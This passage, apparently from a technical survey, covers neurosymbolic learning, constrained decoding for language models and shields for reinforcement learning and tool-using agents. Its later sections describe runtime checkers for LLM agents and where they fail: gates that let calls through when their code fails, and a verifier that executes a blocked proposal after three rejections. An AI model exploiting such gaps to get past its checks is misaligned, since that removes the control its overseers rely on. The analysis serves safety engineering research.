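One response is to keep the exact calculation and run it on better hardware. Older systems evaluate a circuit node by node, often without a graphics processor (GPU), because the connections between nodes are too irregular. KLay sorts the nodes into layers, each of which contains only additions or only multiplications and depends only on the layer before, so a GPU can compute a whole layer at once. Maene and colleagues report speedups of several orders of magnitude.

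For two-digit addition, the original DeepProbLog takes 35 milliseconds per question, while DeepLog, which uses KLay, takes 1.5 microseconds on a GPU. For three digits, the times are 132 and 0.15 milliseconds. For four digits, Derkinderen and colleagues give no time for DeepProbLog, and DeepLog takes 54 milliseconds, about 350 times as long as for three. These times exclude compilation. The GPU makes each step much faster, but the number of steps still grows very rapidly with the number of digits.

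A better program can help more than a faster processor. People add long numbers column by column, carrying as they go, and a program written that way leads to a much smaller circuit while keeping the probabilities exact. Using such a program, DeepLog added ten-digit numbers with 85.0% accuracy and took 6.1 milliseconds per batch of questions, compared with 5.2 for one-digit numbers. However, this depends on the regular structure of addition, which many problems lack.

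### Searching, sampling proofs and learning to count

DPNL (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) replaces compilation with a search. It fixes one symbol at a time and calls a subprogram, the oracle, to check whether the symbols fixed so far already determine the answer. If they do, the search skips all combinations of the remaining symbols. For example, if the target is 63, last digits of 8 and 4 give a sum that ends in 2, so the oracle can reject all 100 combinations of the other two digits. Valentin and colleagues prove that the search ends with the exact probability as long as the oracle's definite answers are correct and it can always decide once every symbol is fixed. If the oracle often can't decide earlier, the search takes longer but still gives the exact probability.

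A variant, ApproxDPNL, can stop early and still give certified bounds. In the example with the digits 1 or 7 and 2 or 3, the sum could at first be 3 with any probability between 0 and 1:

1. The search tries "1 and 2", which gives 3. The lower bound rises to 0.72.
2. It tries 7 for the first image. No second digit can bring the sum down to 3, so the upper bound falls by 0.2 to 0.80.
3. Only "1 and 3" remains, with probability 0.08. Checking it would lower the upper bound to 0.72.

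If the search stops after the second step, the midpoint, 0.76, is within 0.04 of the true value. The first step is enough to show that 3 is the most probable sum, because all other sums together have a probability of at most 0.28. The bounds are calculated from the network's probabilities, so they can be correct even if the network misclassified the images.

Scallop, a language based on the database language Datalog, attaches a tag to every fact and passes the tags along during derivation. The choice of tags determines whether the same program computes truth values, probabilities or gradients (*Scallop*, 2023). Scallop usually keeps only the k most probable proofs of each answer. The time this saves depends on the task. When Sinha and colleagues trained systems to tell whether a picture shows a red shape above a blue circle, DeepProbLog took 755 milliseconds per training example and Scallop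 took 13. On one-digit addition, where there is little to save, DeepProbLog took 5.8 milliseconds and Scallop took 6.5.

Discarding proofs can change the answer. In the example where a sum of 3 has two readings with probabilities 0.28 and 0.18, its total probability is 0.46. If the program keeps only one proof per answer, 3 is left with 0.28 and ranks below 2, which has probability 0.42. The user can choose how many proofs to keep but can't control how large the resulting error may be.

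A-NeSI trains a second network to do the counting. It generates random digit probabilities, draws digits from them and uses the symbolic program to add the digits. The second network learns to predict the sum from the probabilities, without images or human labels. It predicts the sum digit by digit, because a separate output for every possible sum would mean billions of outputs for ten-digit numbers. Van Krieken and colleagues report that A-NeSI handles additions with 15 digits per number, compared with 4 for its competitors, and Sudoku grids of 9 × 9 instead of 4 × 4. The method offers no bounds on its error. Users must also supply a distribution from which to draw the random probabilities, which *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* calls a significant limitation.

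A-NeSI can predict an answer in two ways, and the program computes the final answer in only one of them. In symbolic prediction, the system takes the most probable digits and the program adds them. In neural prediction, the second network outputs the sum, so a trained approximation replaces the rule. A symbolic pruner can restore part of the guarantee that answers follow the rule by removing options that no valid answer could contain. For two single digits, for example, it rules out 19 because the highest possible sum is 18.

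Valentin and colleagues compared these methods on digit addition. The table gives accuracy and seconds of reasoning per training example:

| | Probabilities | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | exact | 91.0%, 0.48 s | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| DPNL | exact | 91.0%, 0.03 s | 87.4%, 0.48 s | 83.2%, 6.1 s | timeout |
| ApproxDPNL, time limit | certified bounds | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 86.4%, 0.03 s | 82.7%, 0.27 s | 72.3%, 1.9 s |
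| Scallop, best k proofs | approximate | 82.6%, 0.02 s | 75.2%, 0.95 s | timeout | timeout |
| A-NeSI, with explanations | approximate | 89.5%, 0.02 s | 77.1%, 0.02 s | 65.8%, 0.03 s | 70.2%, 0.03 s |

A-NeSI's running time hardly grows with the length of the numbers, so it remains the natural choice for very large problems if an approximation is acceptable. Its accuracy here reflects short training, as it had earlier reached 92.6% on four digits with 100 passes through the data. All methods trained for longer on eight digits, where ApproxDPNL's result varied by 26 percentage points between runs. The comparison also omits DeepLog, whose column-by-column program calculated exact probabilities for ten digits.

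Certified bounds can be too wide to be useful for training. ApproxDPNL had to judge from pictures whether Sudoku grids were valid. On 4 × 4 grids, it got 53.4% right with a limit of 0.06 seconds per example, little better than guessing, and 88.0% with a limit of 0.08 seconds. On 9 × 9 grids, exact search ran out of time, while the version with a time limit got 75.7% right.

### The independence assumption

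All these calculations multiply the network's outputs, which assumes the symbols are independent given the image. That assumption is harmless for two separate photographs of digits. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) describe cases where it is not, such as a self-driving car whose view is partly blocked.

Suppose a lorry hides most of a crossing, and the camera catches a patch of red. It is either a traffic light or a pedestrian's coat, with equal probability, and it can't be both. The car should certainly stop. But if the network reports 0.5 for each symbol, the program calculates

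probability of stop = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

because multiplication gives a probability of 0.25 to the impossible case that there is neither. Independent outputs can make "stop" certain only if one of them equals 1, and then the network is certain of something the image doesn't show. Training on the label "stop" rewards just that, since the loss reaches zero only when one of the outputs is 1.

Researchers disagree about how much this harms learning. Van Krieken and others first criticised the assumption in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024). *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) replies that their conclusions rest on a non-standard semantic loss that leaves out negative examples, such as images on which the car should not stop. In the reply's experiments, the assumption even helped prevent training from settling on only one of several permitted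 answers. The reply defends how such systems learn, but it does not remove the limit on what independent outputs can express, and the lorry example depends only on that limit.

The 2025 paper by van Krieken and colleagues adds that a network able to express the right probabilities may still fail to learn them. If an image fully determines the symbols, independent outputs can represent them perfectly, but training may still lead the network to different symbols.

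A more general reply is that independence is a modelling choice. Marra and colleagues note in the workshop paper that DeepProbLog needs independence only for its basic random choices, and that its rules can build dependent symbols from them. Derkinderen and colleagues show how, with an earthquake whose probability depends on whether there is a burglary. The same method works for the lorry. The network outputs three numbers instead of two:

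- red light: 0.5
- pedestrian if there is a red light: 0
- pedestrian if there is no red light: 1

Two rules select the number that applies, and the program derives "stop" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 without identifying the patch of red. Other systems, such as Markov logic, let symbols depend on one another directly. Some newer ones do this by generating all the symbols jointly by diffusion, a method best known from image generators.

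Designers have to anticipate which symbols depend on one another. To allow for every possible dependence among ten true-or-false symbols, the network would need 1,023 outputs instead of 10, and the program would have to count over all of them.

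## Can a network be built so that its outputs cannot break a rule?

A logic program that defines "stop" cannot break its own rule, but many rules restrict the answer without determining it. A rule that a route must be unbroken, for example, still allows many routes. For such rules, designers can give the network a final layer that assigns probability zero to every forbidden combination of outputs, so the system chooses only among permitted ones.

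### A layer that removes forbidden combinations

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, introduced a layer that computes the probability of an output y for an input x in three steps:

1. The network supplies a learned distribution q(y | x) over all combinations of outputs, whether permitted or not.
2. The layer multiplies each probability by c(x, y), which is 1 if the combination satisfies the rule and 0 if it breaks it.
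3. The layer divides the results by their sum, Z(x), so that they add up to 1 again.

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

In the stop rule, let the network again give red light 0.6, pedestrian 0.3 and stop 0.5, and treat these as independent probabilities. Five of the eight combinations obey the rule:

| Permitted combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, pedestrian, stop | 0.09 | 0.14 |
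| Red light, no pedestrian, stop | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| No red light, pedestrian, stop | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Neither, stop | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Neither, don't stop | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The "before" column adds up to Z = 0.64, the same probability that semantic loss assigns to this rule. The probability of stopping rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.64 ≈ 0.78, and the probability of a red light falls from 0.6 to 0.47.

The learned distribution doesn't have to treat the symbols as independent. One option Ahmed and colleagues describe is a weighted mixture of several distributions, each of which does treat them as independent. Two components are enough in the example of the lorry that hides a crossing, one with a red light and no pedestrian and the other with a pedestrian and no red light.

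Both q and c are circuits, like those DeepProbLog compiles, so the layer can compute Z without listing every combination. In a simpler version, the network sets the weights inside the rule's circuit, which contains no forbidden combinations.

Training minimises −log p(y | x), which equals −log q(y | x) + log Z(x). This loss depends only on how q divides its probability among the permitted outputs. Semantic loss, which is −log Z for independent outputs, rewards a network for moving probability away from forbidden combinations, but this loss does not. The layer enforces the rule, so a developer who removes the layer cannot expect the network to comply.

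### Results against soft constraints

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the experiments on grid paths and sushi rankings in which semantic loss had left many violations. They added a harder task, finding the route with the lowest total weight across a 12 × 12 map from the video game Warcraft II, where terrain that is harder to cross, such as water, has a higher weight. One method used for comparison combined semantic loss with an entropy term, which rewards confident predictions.

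| | Ordinary training | Semantic loss | Semantic loss with entropy term | Semantic probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, obey the rule | 7.0% | 75.2% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Paths, completely correct | 5.6% | 28.5% | 30.1% | 37.6% |
| Rankings, obey the rule | 2.7% | 69.8% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Rankings, completely correct | 1.0% | 15.0% | 18.2% | 20.8% |
| Warcraft, obey the rule | 56.9% | 61.2% | – | 100% |
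| Warcraft, completely correct | 55.0% | 59.4% | – | 78.2% |

The layer improved accuracy as well as compliance, most clearly on the Warcraft maps. But nearly four fifths of its rankings were still wrong, though all were valid rankings. Ahmed and colleagues also found that the layer got slightly fewer individual squares right than semantic loss did on the Warcraft maps (96.3% against 97.7%). On that measure, a broken route that matches the correct one on almost every square scores higher than a valid detour that differs on many.

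*MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) achieves compliance by writing the rule as a list of permitted cases and building one output branch for each. If a number x must be at least 2 or at most −2, the first branch adds 2 to a quantity that cannot be negative, and the second subtracts such a quantity from −2. Another variable selects the branch, and the network learns during training which branch suits the data. The method handles rules involving sums and inequalities of real numbers, such as a speed limit for a robot arm. However, the list can become enormous, and Ahmed and colleagues estimate that their route-finding tasks would need trillions of cases.

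Some designs guarantee less than is claimed for them. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (Nye, 2025) describes networks that make logical violations "mathematically impossible". The networks compute "and" with a sigmoid curve whose steepness is set by a parameter, β. At β = 10, "true and false" comes out as about 0.007 instead of 0. Nye's error bounds approach zero only as β grows without limit.

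### Obeying a rule by denying its premise

Suppose the network is fairly sure of a red light but strongly inclined to drive on: red light 0.9, pedestrian 0.1, stop 0.02. Its most probable combination is a red light, no pedestrian and no stop, which the rule forbids. The permitted combinations have these probabilities before the layer rescales them:

- all four combinations in which the car stops: 0.02 in total
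- no red light, no pedestrian, don't stop: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.088

The combinations that obey the rule have a total probability of about 0.108. After the layer divides each one's probability by this total, "no red light, no pedestrian, don't stop" is the most probable, at 0.82. The probability of a red light has dropped from 0.9 to 0.17, and the probability of stopping is 0.18. The car drives on, and its output obeys the rule because it includes "no red light".

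The arithmetic is correct, but it uses the decision to drive on as evidence about the traffic light, as logical losses do in training. MultiplexNet has the same weakness because, for the stop rule, one branch would always stop and the other would always output an empty road.

The remedy is to settle the premise before the rule acts on the conclusion. The probabilities of a red light and a pedestrian then stay at 0.9 and 0.1. At least one of them is present with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91, and in those cases the layer permits only "stop". On an empty road the network's own 0.02 applies, so

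probability of stop = 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.02 ≈ 0.91

The semantic probabilistic layer can work from premise to conclusion if the premise is part of its input, because a rule may refer to given facts as well as to outputs. In the grid experiment, the input lists which connections exist, so the layer cannot make a broken route valid by adding a connection. For the stop rule, a separate network could classify the light as red or not and pass the result to the layer as a fact. DeepProbLog's definitions also work in this direction, as does a program that reads the detections and overrides the brakes.

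*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a layer that sets the outputs one at a time, in an order the designer chooses. Each output takes the most probable value that the rule still permits, given the values already set. Beforehand, the layer works backwards through the order to derive extra constraints, so that early choices never leave a later output without a permitted value.

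With the order red light, pedestrian, stop, the layer sets the red light to true (probability 0.9) and the pedestrian to false (0.1), which leaves "stop" as the only option. It then changes the probabilities of "stop" (0.02) and "don't stop" (0.98) as little as it can while making "stop" the larger, which puts both almost exactly at 0.5. If "stop" came first, the layer would choose "don't stop" at 0.98 and then have to set the red light to false. Both orders guarantee that the output obeys the rule, but the rule determines whether the car stops only in the first.

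Not every rule should change the conclusion to match the premise. If a network scores "cat" at 0.55 and "animal" at 0.02, it could reasonably satisfy the rule that every cat is an animal by withdrawing "cat" instead of raising "animal". Holding the premise fixed also does nothing to correct a premise that is wrong, such as a misread traffic light.

CASPER's main purpose is speed. On 12 × 12 Warcraft maps, all its routes were valid and 78.7% were optimal, while the network alone produced 62.5% valid and 59.7% optimal routes. In this comparison, which encoded routes step by step, the semantic probabilistic layer exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example. On 30 × 30 maps, every earlier exact method exceeded the time limit. CASPER's routes were still all valid, but only 12.1% were optimal.

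Konathala and colleagues also trained a network with CASPER and then removed the layer. On the smaller maps, only 60.5% of its routes were valid, slightly fewer than for a network that had never had the layer. Adding CASPER to a finished network without retraining made all routes valid and 78.3% of them optimal. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from enforcing the rule during use. However, the computation needed for the preparatory step grows exponentially with the number of outputs that constrain one another.

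### Masking tokens in a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest. A token is forbidden if no continuation could make the text valid once that token is added. If the output must be JSON, a common format for structured data, masking can block a closing bracket that doesn't match the opening one.

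The rule is usually a grammar, a formal description of which strings are well formed. XGrammar, a widely used tool, prepares many of the masks in advance to save time. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that XGrammar works with vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for running language models.

A grammar checks only form. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; POPL 2026) gives an example in which a model was supposed to rewrite a program but began an English explanation instead. The grammar accepted the sentence because its words could be parsed as a series of function calls.

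ChopChop therefore also checks what the program means. Suppose a model must write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, and has so far written "1+2". ChopChop blocks another "+", because the 2 would then be complete and even. It permits another "2", because the text could still become "1+221". For each proposed token, it goes through the following steps:

1. It builds a finite description of all the programs that the text could still become, even if there are infinitely many.
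2. It applies functions supplied by the user that remove programs violating the requirement.
3. It checks whether any programs remain. If none do, it rejects the token and the model tries another.

Nagy and colleagues tested this on two tasks with three small code models at five levels of randomness. One task was to rewrite a program without changing what it computes, and the other was to write TypeScript code that compiles.

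| Successful runs | No constraint | Grammar only | Grammar and meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent program (150 runs) | 26 | 39 | 124 |
| TypeScript that compiles (1,080 runs) | 781 | 651 | 932 |

A run in the last column also counts as a failure if it reaches the time limit without a finished program, so a failure there doesn't mean that ChopChop returned a program that broke its rules. In one case, a model declared a variable as constant and later tried to change it. Type checking can block the change, but by then the declaration is already in the text. Models in this position often continue with blank space or comments.

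The grammar alone made the TypeScript results worse because it covered only part of the language and excluded many programs that would have compiled. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a general problem and finds that small models benefit more than large ones when the constraint fits the target language.

### How masking distorts probabilities

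Masking guarantees a valid output, provided that generation finishes, but it can change which valid outputs are likely. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. If the model continued freely, it would produce a valid output 1% of the time after A and always after B. The probabilities of a valid output are then

- through A: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
- through B: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

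Among valid outputs, the probability of A should therefore be 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 8%, but masking makes it 90%. The mask leaves the probabilities of both tokens unchanged because each can lead to a valid output. After A, it allows only continuations that are very unlikely under the model.

The semantic probabilistic layer avoids this distortion because it rescales complete outputs. For a language model, the equivalent correction is to multiply each token's probability by the chance of a valid ending after it, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves:

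correct probability = model's probability × chance of a valid ending after the token / chance before it

For A, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, again 8%. But computing the chance of a valid ending would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this intractable. It also describes constrained models that repeat themselves endlessly, which happens more often with smaller models.

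One simple way to get the right distribution is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs. In the example, this takes about nine attempts per valid output, and a strict grammar can require far more. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding as an alternative that takes less computation. Their algorithm, ASAp, initially treats every permitted token as leading to a valid ending. As it draws more samples, it records dead ends and lowers its estimates of how likely the tokens that led there are to produce valid outputs. In the example, A's share would gradually fall from 90% towards 8%.

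ASAp can need many samples to reach the right distribution. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) also records dead ends, but uses them to avoid repeating failed attempts while sampling from exactly the right distribution. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model, SHIM, to estimate the chance of a valid ending. SHIM uses information that the masking program already keeps about its position in the grammar, and they train it once for each grammar on 1,000 unconstrained outputs.

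SHIM's distributions were on average four to five times closer to the correct one than those from masking, by a standard measure of divergence, on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. The fastest version with full information took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Özgü and colleagues limited ASAp to 100 samples per grammar, too few to converge, because running it longer was impractical. On one full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single output. SHIM keeps the mask, so an error in its estimates can affect which valid output the model produces but cannot lead to an invalid one.

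### Do format constraints make answers worse?

Many developers require JSON from language models so that other software can read the answers, and several studies have found that this lowers accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. It compared free text with four formats, testing six open-weight models on questions in mathematics, science and logic. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the format by masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Better sampling, such as the grammar-aligned decoding that two of the paper's authors helped develop, can recover only the smaller loss.

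The models regained most of the lost accuracy when they reasoned in free text before formatting the answer. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) similarly attributes the loss to writing formatted output before the reasoning is complete. Newer commercial models had less trouble in Lee and colleagues' tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost no accuracy on average. GPT-5.4 nano improved slightly when asked for a format but lost 15.9 points when the format was enforced, with almost all of the loss in formats other than JSON.

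Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that many comparisons are unfair because the constrained and unconstrained models receive different prompts. In their experiments, constrained models did as well as unconstrained ones or better when both had the same prompt and required format. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from also ruling out impossible answers, such as text where the answer must be an integer.

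They also prove that masking the final answer cannot make a correct answer less likely, as long as the reasoning before it stays the same and the mask permits the answer. At each step, masking divides the answer's probability by the total probability of the permitted tokens, which is never more than 1. The distortion described above can still occur. If the correct answer begins with B, its probability is 0.1 with or without the mask, so masking does no harm, but it misses most of the possible benefit because the correct distribution would give B a probability of 0.92.

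The two studies also score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program cannot extract it in the required format, so enforcing the format can raise the score without improving the reasoning. Lee and colleagues tried to credit correct answers even when they were formatted incorrectly. The proof doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning itself, and those constraints may exclude the steps that lead to the right answer.

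By contrast, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points on three models, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The gpt-oss figure is noisy, but the loss on Llama is too large to assume that masking is generally harmless. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, so developers have to measure the effect on the model they intend to use.

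Training can also adapt the model to the constraint. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask during reinforcement learning and rewards complete outputs, so the model learns which permitted tokens lead to good results. This changes the model's weights but not the grammar.

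## How does a shield overrule the actions of a learned policy?

A shield calculates in advance which situations still allow a safe continuation. During use, it blocks or replaces any action that could lead out of them. This prevents actions that are harmless now but make an accident unavoidable later, for which a hard constraint on single outputs is not enough. For example, a car that drives on for another second may no longer have room to stop.

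Shields are used in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step the learner observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy, usually a neural network, gives each action a probability in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. A negative reward for crashing is only a soft constraint, and the learner has to crash before it can learn from the penalty.

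### Computing which states are safe

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from two inputs. The first is a safety specification, which uses a logic with operators such as "always" and "next" to state what must never happen. The second is an abstract model of the environment, which covers only the features that matter for safety and describes everything the environment might do next, without assigning probabilities.

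Their running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The learner's task is to save energy within these limits.

The computation treats control as a game against an environment that always makes the worst move the model allows:

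1. Mark every state that violates the specification as unsafe.
2. Mark every other state in which each available action could lead to an unsafe state.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.

The unmarked states form the winning region, from which the controller can stay safe indefinitely. The shield permits an action only if every possible next state lies in this region. It blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

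Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the specification always holds if the environment behaves as the model allows, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation.

### A car with 55 metres of free road

Take a car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s²:

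stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 400 / 10 = 40 m

The car is in the winning region if it has at least 40 m of free road. If the shield decides once per second, the car travels 20 m between decisions at its current speed, so the shield lets it keep that speed only if at least 60 m are free. At 55 m the car is still in the winning region, but it has to brake now.

Suppose a sensor reads 65 m when the true distance to an obstacle is 55 m. The shield permits the car to drive on, and a second later the car has 35 m left but needs 40 m to stop. Even if it then brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The shield enforced a correct rule that training could not change, but it applied the rule to a wrong distance.

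If the designers know that the error never exceeds 10 m, they can subtract 10 m from every reading. The shield then brakes at any reading below 70 m, which prevents this accident but sometimes stops the car too early.

### Before or after the policy's choice

A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) note in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that a preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that can work with a restricted list, while a post-posed shield works with any algorithm. A post-posed shield can also protect a policy that has finished learning.

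When a shield replaces an action during training, the trainer must decide how to reward the action the policy chose. If the policy chose to drive on and the shield braked instead, the trainer can either penalise driving on or assign it the reward for braking. A penalty discourages the unsafe choice but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids it. Assigning the reward for braking gives the policy no reason to avoid driving on at all. With either method, the shield has to stay in place after training, like the output layers in the previous section.

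Alshiekh and colleagues found that in a simulated drive around a block, the shielded learner never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end. In the video game Seaquest, a shield that made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out prevented all rule violations and left performance unchanged.

When the environment involves chance, there may be no completely safe action. Pranger and Könighofer therefore compute the risk of each action, which is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Their shield permits actions whose risk is below a chosen threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones.

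One test used a grid where an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without a shield, the agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In a second grid, an adversary patrolled and the threshold was zero. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and avoid the adversary, but the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably.

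The threshold limits the risk of each decision, but these risks can add up. An agent that takes a new 1% risk at each of 100 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one violation.

### Shields that use uncertain perception

A shield that simply accepts or rejects actions has to turn a sensor's "obstacle with probability 0.6" into yes or no. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, keep the probability. A logic program with neural predicates, as in DeepProbLog, uses it to calculate how likely each action is to be safe. The shield then reweights the policy:

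new probability of an action = old probability × probability that the action is safe / probability that the old policy acts safely

In their example, there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. To keep the calculation short, suppose the policy accelerates or brakes with probability 0.5 each, and braking is always safe:

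- old policy acts safely: 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64
- new probability of accelerating: 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.64 ≈ 0.22
- new probability of braking: 0.5 × 1 / 0.64 ≈ 0.78

The probability of a safe action rises from 0.64 to 0.84. The calculation is the same as in the semantic probabilistic layer, except that each option's factor can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Because the formula is differentiable, the reward can train the policy through the shield. Yang and colleagues also apply semantic loss to the probability that the shielded policy acts safely. This probability covers all available actions, so the policy can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it.

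Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state, as measured by the program's own probabilities. This guarantee is weaker than that of Alshiekh and colleagues. The shield rules out an action only if the program assigns it zero probability of being safe. The rules are fixed, but the system enforces them only to the degree that perception is certain. In the example, the car still accelerates 22% of the time and crashes 16% of the time.

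Yang and colleagues tested the probabilistic shield in two simple games and a car-racing simulation. They compared it with a shield that rejects actions and with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, used without a shield. With noisy sensors, the probabilistic shield led to 51.3% fewer violations than PPO alone and 24.5% fewer than the rejecting shield, and it earned slightly more reward than either. Keeping the probabilities was worthwhile even though the sensors were more than 99% accurate.

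### Checking the actions of software agents

Language-model agents act through tool calls, structured commands that can, for example, cancel a flight booking. Some tools carry out any well-formed call, even if company policy forbids it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this problem in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. In 78% of a GPT-4o mini agent's failures, the final database was wrong even though no tool had reported an error.

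Each of the four added gates is a short program that compares a proposed call with the database and rejects it if it breaks a rule. One gate checks the fare, timing and insurance before a cancellation. The gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repetition found almost the same gain. The share of tasks completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this result was not repeated.

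The gates helped most on a task in which the customer lies to get a cancellation. Agents with gates solved it in all 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most one of 16, because the gate relies on the database, not the customer's claims. But if a gate's code fails, the system lets the call through. The rules would be authoritative only if the system rejected the call instead.

Gates can help only if agents attempt forbidden actions and the tools would carry them out. On retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden calls, success went from 62.5% without gates to 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) also measured gates on τ²-bench and found no significant effect.

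Some rules concern the order of actions, so enforcing them requires a record of earlier events. For example, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) can refuse a call until the agent has called the authentication tool. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that existing security benchmarks mostly lack approvals, timestamps and state changes, so a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts as formal checks on those benchmarks.

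*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the game method to written manuals. A travel manual might forbid flights under 500 km and require the agent to check the distance before any booking. A language model translates the manual into formal rules once, with no guarantee that the translation is correct. An algorithm then computes which tool calls are unsafe and which bring the task closer to completion, whatever the tools return. When MENTOR blocks a call, it gives the agent the rule and a suggested next step.

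The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed correctly in all five runs, with standard errors of 5 to 8 percentage points:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

MENTOR's suggestions seem to help. On the operations tasks, the open-weight model Gemma 4 scored 51% on its own, 62% with AgentSpec, which enforces fixed rules, and 72% with MENTOR. Anand and colleagues observed that agents without guidance often repeated the same blocked call.

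*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results with a language model as the checker. In one setting the checker intercepted 94% of forbidden proposals, but agents rarely found a permitted way to finish. At most 5.3% of tasks in any setting succeeded without a violation, and token use rose to 2.0–2.8 times the original. The agents used small models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters. After three rejections in a row the system carried out the last proposal anyway, so it did not always enforce its rules, although this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the checked runs. The extra token use comes from using a language model as the checker, whereas the gates of Reddy and colleagues make no model calls.

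### When the model or the rules are wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model of the environment. If the environment does something the model excludes, their construction counts the game as won, and the shield then permits every action. They argue that some model is unavoidable, because nobody can tell which actions are unsafe without knowing what the actions do. The model can be rough, as long as it includes everything that might happen.

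A shield with an incomplete model can cause more violations than having no shield. In Yang and colleagues' car-racing simulation, the rejecting shield caused 18% more violations than PPO alone, even with perfect sensors, which detected nearby grass but did not capture the car's inertia. In the braking example, this would be like measuring the free distance but not the speed. The probabilistic shield halved violations in the same simulation, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the agent being able to take small risks and learn from them.

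Another reply is to learn the model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the environment's probabilities from experience, makes pessimistic assumptions where data are scarce, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield does not need a complete model at the start, but the actions it permits depend on the data.

*ToolGuardian* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls with a logic program, acknowledges that mistaken rules remain a problem for shields too. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) accordingly defines strict enforcement relative to fixed predicates and does not claim that an action is safe in every sense.

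### When the shield blocks too much

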